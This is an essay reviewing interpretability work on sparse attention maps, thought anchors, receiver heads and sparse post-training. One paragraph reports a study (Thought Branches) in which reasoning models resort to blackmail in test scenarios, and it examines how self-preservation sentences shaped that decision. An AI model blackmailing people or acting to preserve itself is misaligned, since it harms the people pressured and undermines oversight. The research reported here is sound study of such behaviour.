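The number of token comparisons in a long text leads engineers to skip some of them, and it also makes attention hard for researchers to inspect. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one head's attention map has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 GB at two bytes each. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, at 3.84 TB, though the paper's own inputs, 34 layers with eight heads each, give 5.44 TB. The paper proposes keeping only a sparse version of each map and using it to trace how information reaches the output.

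### Searching for the top blocks

Stream adapts a selector designed to speed up inference. It divides the text into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and keeps k blocks of keys for each block of queries in every head. To find them, it cuts the text into k equal stretches, halves each one, scores the 2k halves, and keeps the best k. It then repeats the halving, scoring, and selection until each stretch is a single block. A half's score is the highest dot product between a query in the query block and a key in the first readable block of that half.

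A trace of 10,000 tokens has about 313 blocks. With k = 6, the search takes about six rounds and scores at most 72 of them. This is fast, but the search can discard a decisive sentence in the middle of a stretch without comparing it with the query, because the block at the start of the stretch scored low.

Rosser and colleagues then choose k by binary search, looking for the smallest value at which the model, using only the kept blocks, still produces the same two output tokens as before. They leave the first three layers dense because pruning there damages the model.

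The method pruned 97 to 99% of attention links on reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It pruned 90 to 96% on RULER needle prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B. The masks for the reasoning traces took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than dense maps, because a mask stores one index for a pair of blocks, while a dense map stores 1,024 weights.

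### Subtracting a failed run

To trace a needle's path through Gemma 3 1B, Rosser and colleagues used a 1,000-token prompt with the needle about halfway through. The model retrieved the needle with k = 6 but not with k = 3. They subtracted the k = 3 masks from the k = 6 masks in all layers and heads and drew the remaining connections as a network. The needle's information appeared to reach the output along two paths, one through blocks 18 and 19, shortly after the needle, and one through the last few blocks of the prompt.

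This is a reasonable way to generate a hypothesis, but the subtraction can keep irrelevant connections and remove relevant ones. Going from k = 3 to k = 6 lets most query blocks read three more blocks in every head, and many of these connections presumably have nothing to do with the needle. The subtraction also removes connections that both masks contain from the drawing, even if the needle's path runs through them. The smaller mask need not be a subset of the larger one, because the search starts from three stretches when k = 3 and six when k = 6, and so scores different blocks.

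Two further runs would test the drawn path. The first would add only the path's connections to the failing mask, which should restore the answer if the mask failed because it lacked them. The second would remove only those connections from the dense model, which should make it lose the answer if they are necessary. Each run would need a control that adds or removes the same number of other connections.

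### What two matching tokens can show

Matching two tokens is a fair criterion on the needle task, where the model has to copy them from the needle, but it is weak evidence on a reasoning trace. After 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the last sentence may be enough to predict the next two tokens, for example when the model is halfway through a stock phrase or repeating a number. The mask would then contain the tokens needed to predict those two, which could be far fewer than the final answer depended on.

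Rosser and colleagues call the criterion a practical heuristic and give some support for it. When k was large enough for two tokens to match, the model typically reproduced the whole output. That makes the threshold less arbitrary. But the criterion, like the benchmark runs that dropped low-attention tokens, tests only whether the kept blocks are sufficient, not whether the model needs any of them.

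The appendix tests the number of dense layers, the number of matching tokens, and time and memory use, but it doesn't compare Stream's masks with random masks that keep the same number of blocks. If random masks also preserved two tokens at k = 10, passing the test would be weak evidence for the blocks that Stream chose at k = 6. If they needed k = 150, the scores would clearly carry information. A fair control would always keep the opening block and the query's own block, because models can collapse without their attention sinks, whatever other blocks the mask keeps.

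The mask can also change the behavior it is meant to explain. Dense models tend to find needles best near the start or end of a prompt, but under Stream's masks, Gemma 3 1B had trouble with needles near the end, and retrieval failed above 8,000 tokens at some settings. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to keeping a fixed number of blocks, k, for each query, which prunes a larger share of the blocks available to late queries. The amount of pruning is unclear because their formula makes k rise with the sparsity setting, which would prune less, while their text says that a higher setting prunes more.

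They list among their limitations that Stream "makes no causal claims". The abstract is bolder, and says that the method preserves "critical retrieval paths".

### Measuring which sentences matter

In the reasoning traces, Rosser and colleagues looked for thought anchors, which *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) defines as sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a model's reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues did intervene, in a study of 20 traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

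Their main measure is resampling. They cut a trace off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They count only the continuations in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, judged by an embedding model. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

importance = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

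where pᵢ is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer i, and qᵢ is the share with it. Suppose that there are only two answers, and that the model gives the right one 30% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it. The importance is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or 0.58.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero; the correct answer is 19. Its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not reveal that sentence's importance, because the resulting calculation comes later. Across all the traces, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had more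 influence than those in which it calculated.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also measures effects that pass through the sentences between them.

### How well attention agrees

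The measure based on attention alone uses receiver heads. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but in a receiver head a few sentences get far more than the rest. This gives the head high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a distribution has a few extreme values. A sentence's receiver-head score is the attention it gets from the heads with the highest kurtosis.

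The table gives the average rank correlation between the three measures over the 20 traces.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |
| Receiver-head score and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head score and blocking | 0.19 |

The correlations are consistent but low. The one between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, but a correlation of 0.22 means the attention ranking accounts for about 5% of the variance in the resampling ranking. Bogdan and colleagues consider such values substantial, since resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. A second round of resampling would show how much agreement the noise allows, as the second replacement did in the RIFT tests.

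Some of the agreement may come from position. Early sentences get higher scores because attention is divided among fewer sentences at that point, and late sentences get higher scores because they are closer on average to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction was to ignore the nearest sentences. The 16 strongest receiver heads also attended to similar sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60 between heads. The mean correlation for randomly selected heads was 0.45, so most of that similarity is not specific to receiver heads.

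Ablating receiver heads gives modest evidence that the model needs them. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% with 512 of the 1,920 heads ablated in order of kurtosis, and to 37.3% with control heads from the same layers ablated instead, so nearly three quarters of the drop also occurred with the controls. In some late layers more than half of the heads were receiver heads, so the control set had to include a few of them, which makes the difference look smaller. With 128 heads ablated, neither group had a significant effect.

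Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance, because the model may write the removed content again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the content stayed out of the trace. It tested four reasoning models in scenarios where the models resort to blackmail. By the original measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. When the removed content stayed out, planning sentences stood out as more important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003).

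Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the models' decisions very little, while sentences sampled from the model at that point changed them much more. Blocking attention may mislead in a similar way, because a model doesn't normally encounter a trace in which it can't attend to one of its own sentences. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they checked blocking against resampling.

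*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) already uses the attention measure as a detector, in a method for protecting reasoning traces from competitors who would train their own models on them. The method scores sentences by the attention they get through receiver heads, treats the highest-scoring ones as thought anchors, and alters them. If the correlation between these scores and resampling is about 0.2 there too, many of the altered sentences will not be the ones that steered the answer.

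### Peaks in the pruned maps

Rosser and colleagues looked for the same heads in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, using blocks of 32 tokens in place of sentences. The attention peaks remained after pruning, so the sparse maps highlight much the same places as the dense ones. But the strongest peaks consistently fell on blocks that set up the problem and blocks that gave the final answer. Rosser and colleagues attribute these peaks to attention sinks at the start and to tokens attending to their close neighbors at the end, neither of which is evidence that later text depended on a reasoning step.

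In longer traces, the other peaks included planning, doubt and self-checking, as in the larger model, while in shorter ones they were mostly calculation. The method also picked out different receiver heads at different context lengths, and Rosser and colleagues say that the heads became harder to identify as the context grew. The list of anchors may therefore also depend on trace length. Rosser and colleagues did no resampling on these traces, though resampling 32-token blocks would have directly tested whether the peaks mattered.

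### Training a model to use few links

Stream prunes a model that learned to use all of its links. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead continue training the model until it relies on very few. They give each query–key pair a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0), and the head's output becomes

o = g₁a₁v₁ + g₂a₂v₂ + … + gₙaₙvₙ

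The gate gⱼ opens at random with a probability that rises with the dot product of the query and key. Because the gate acts after the softmax, closing one link leaves the other weights unchanged. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a set limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above.

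The limit allowed each model a slightly higher loss than it had originally (3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2, and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo-7B). Within that limit, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so an average head used fewer than ten edges per text.

Draye and colleagues then counted how many components each model needed to perform a task. They ranked the attention heads by their effect on the answer, kept the top ones and froze the rest. When copying a letter from earlier in a sequence, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, while the dense one needed 61. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 5 to 97 times fewer edges.

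Their most detailed case is the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which GPT-2 should complete with "small". They approximated the model's feed-forward networks with features, which are directions in its internal vectors that each respond to something recognizable, and computed how strongly the features for "large" influenced the score of "small". In the sparse model, five key–query pairs in late layers mediated 80% of the computed influence, all by carrying information directly from the position of "large" to the last token. In the dense model, more than forty heads mediated the same share.

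Five links are few enough to check by hand, unlike dozens of overlapping ones. But the 80% is a share of the influence between two groups of features, not of the answer's probability, and it was calculated in a linear approximation of the model with the attention weights held fixed. A direct test would be to close those five gates in the real model and see whether it still outputs "small".

The five links are also a poor guide to which words the model relies on. Draye and colleagues found that features for "opposite" as well as "large" shaped the keys at the position these links read. A reader who saw only the links would conclude that the answer came from "large", but the model presumably needs "opposite" just as much. Meister and colleagues found the same problem in sparse classifiers, where a small set of hidden states did not correspond to a small set of inputs.

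### Whether it explains the dense model

Someone who wants to know why an ordinary dense model gave an answer might train a sparse copy and inspect that instead. Draye and colleagues measured how similar the two models are. On two GPT-2 tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads in one model were also among the most important in the other. It is hard to say how far that exceeds chance without knowing how many heads were on each list. The sparse model's individual attention edges overlapped with the dense head's strongest weights by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

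An explanation of the sparse model mostly does not hold for the dense one. At best, it suggests which of the dense model's heads to test. Draye and colleagues acknowledge this, since they aimed to reorganize the computation rather than preserve it. For the same reason, their suggestion that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant goes too far, as did the GLM-5 developers' similar claim.

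*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a way to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Most of the sparse model's parameters are zero, rather than most of its attention weights. The researchers trained it jointly with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors, so that a computation can pass between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. They tested their circuits both by isolating them and by removing them, and report that the circuits are sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

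*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies a similarly strict check to single parameters. A language model writes a rule for when a parameter matters. The rule passes only if, on text not used to write it, ablating the parameter hurts the model where the rule applies and does little elsewhere. In one sparse model, 37% of the nonzero parameters met these conditions on the text used to write the rules, but only 15% did so reliably on new text. In a dense control model, 0.4% did. Attention maps could be tested the same way. An experimenter would use a map to predict which edges matter on new prompts, then cut both those edges and others.

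If people use the sparse model itself, its explanations don't need to transfer to another model. Draye and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this approach at a longer context, using a version of Llama 3.2 1B that has a window of 8,192 tokens and keeps about 0.4% of its edges. It scored about the same as a dense version on two retrieval tests (0.919 against 0.918 and 0.922 against 0.925).

They did not extract circuits from that model, and even when the percentage of edges kept is small, the maps grow quickly with text length. With 0.22% of edges kept on a 64-token text, GPT-2 had at most one edge for every seven queries in a head. With 0.4% kept on 8,192 tokens, each query would have about 16 edges on average in every head, for a total of more than 130,000 edges per head.
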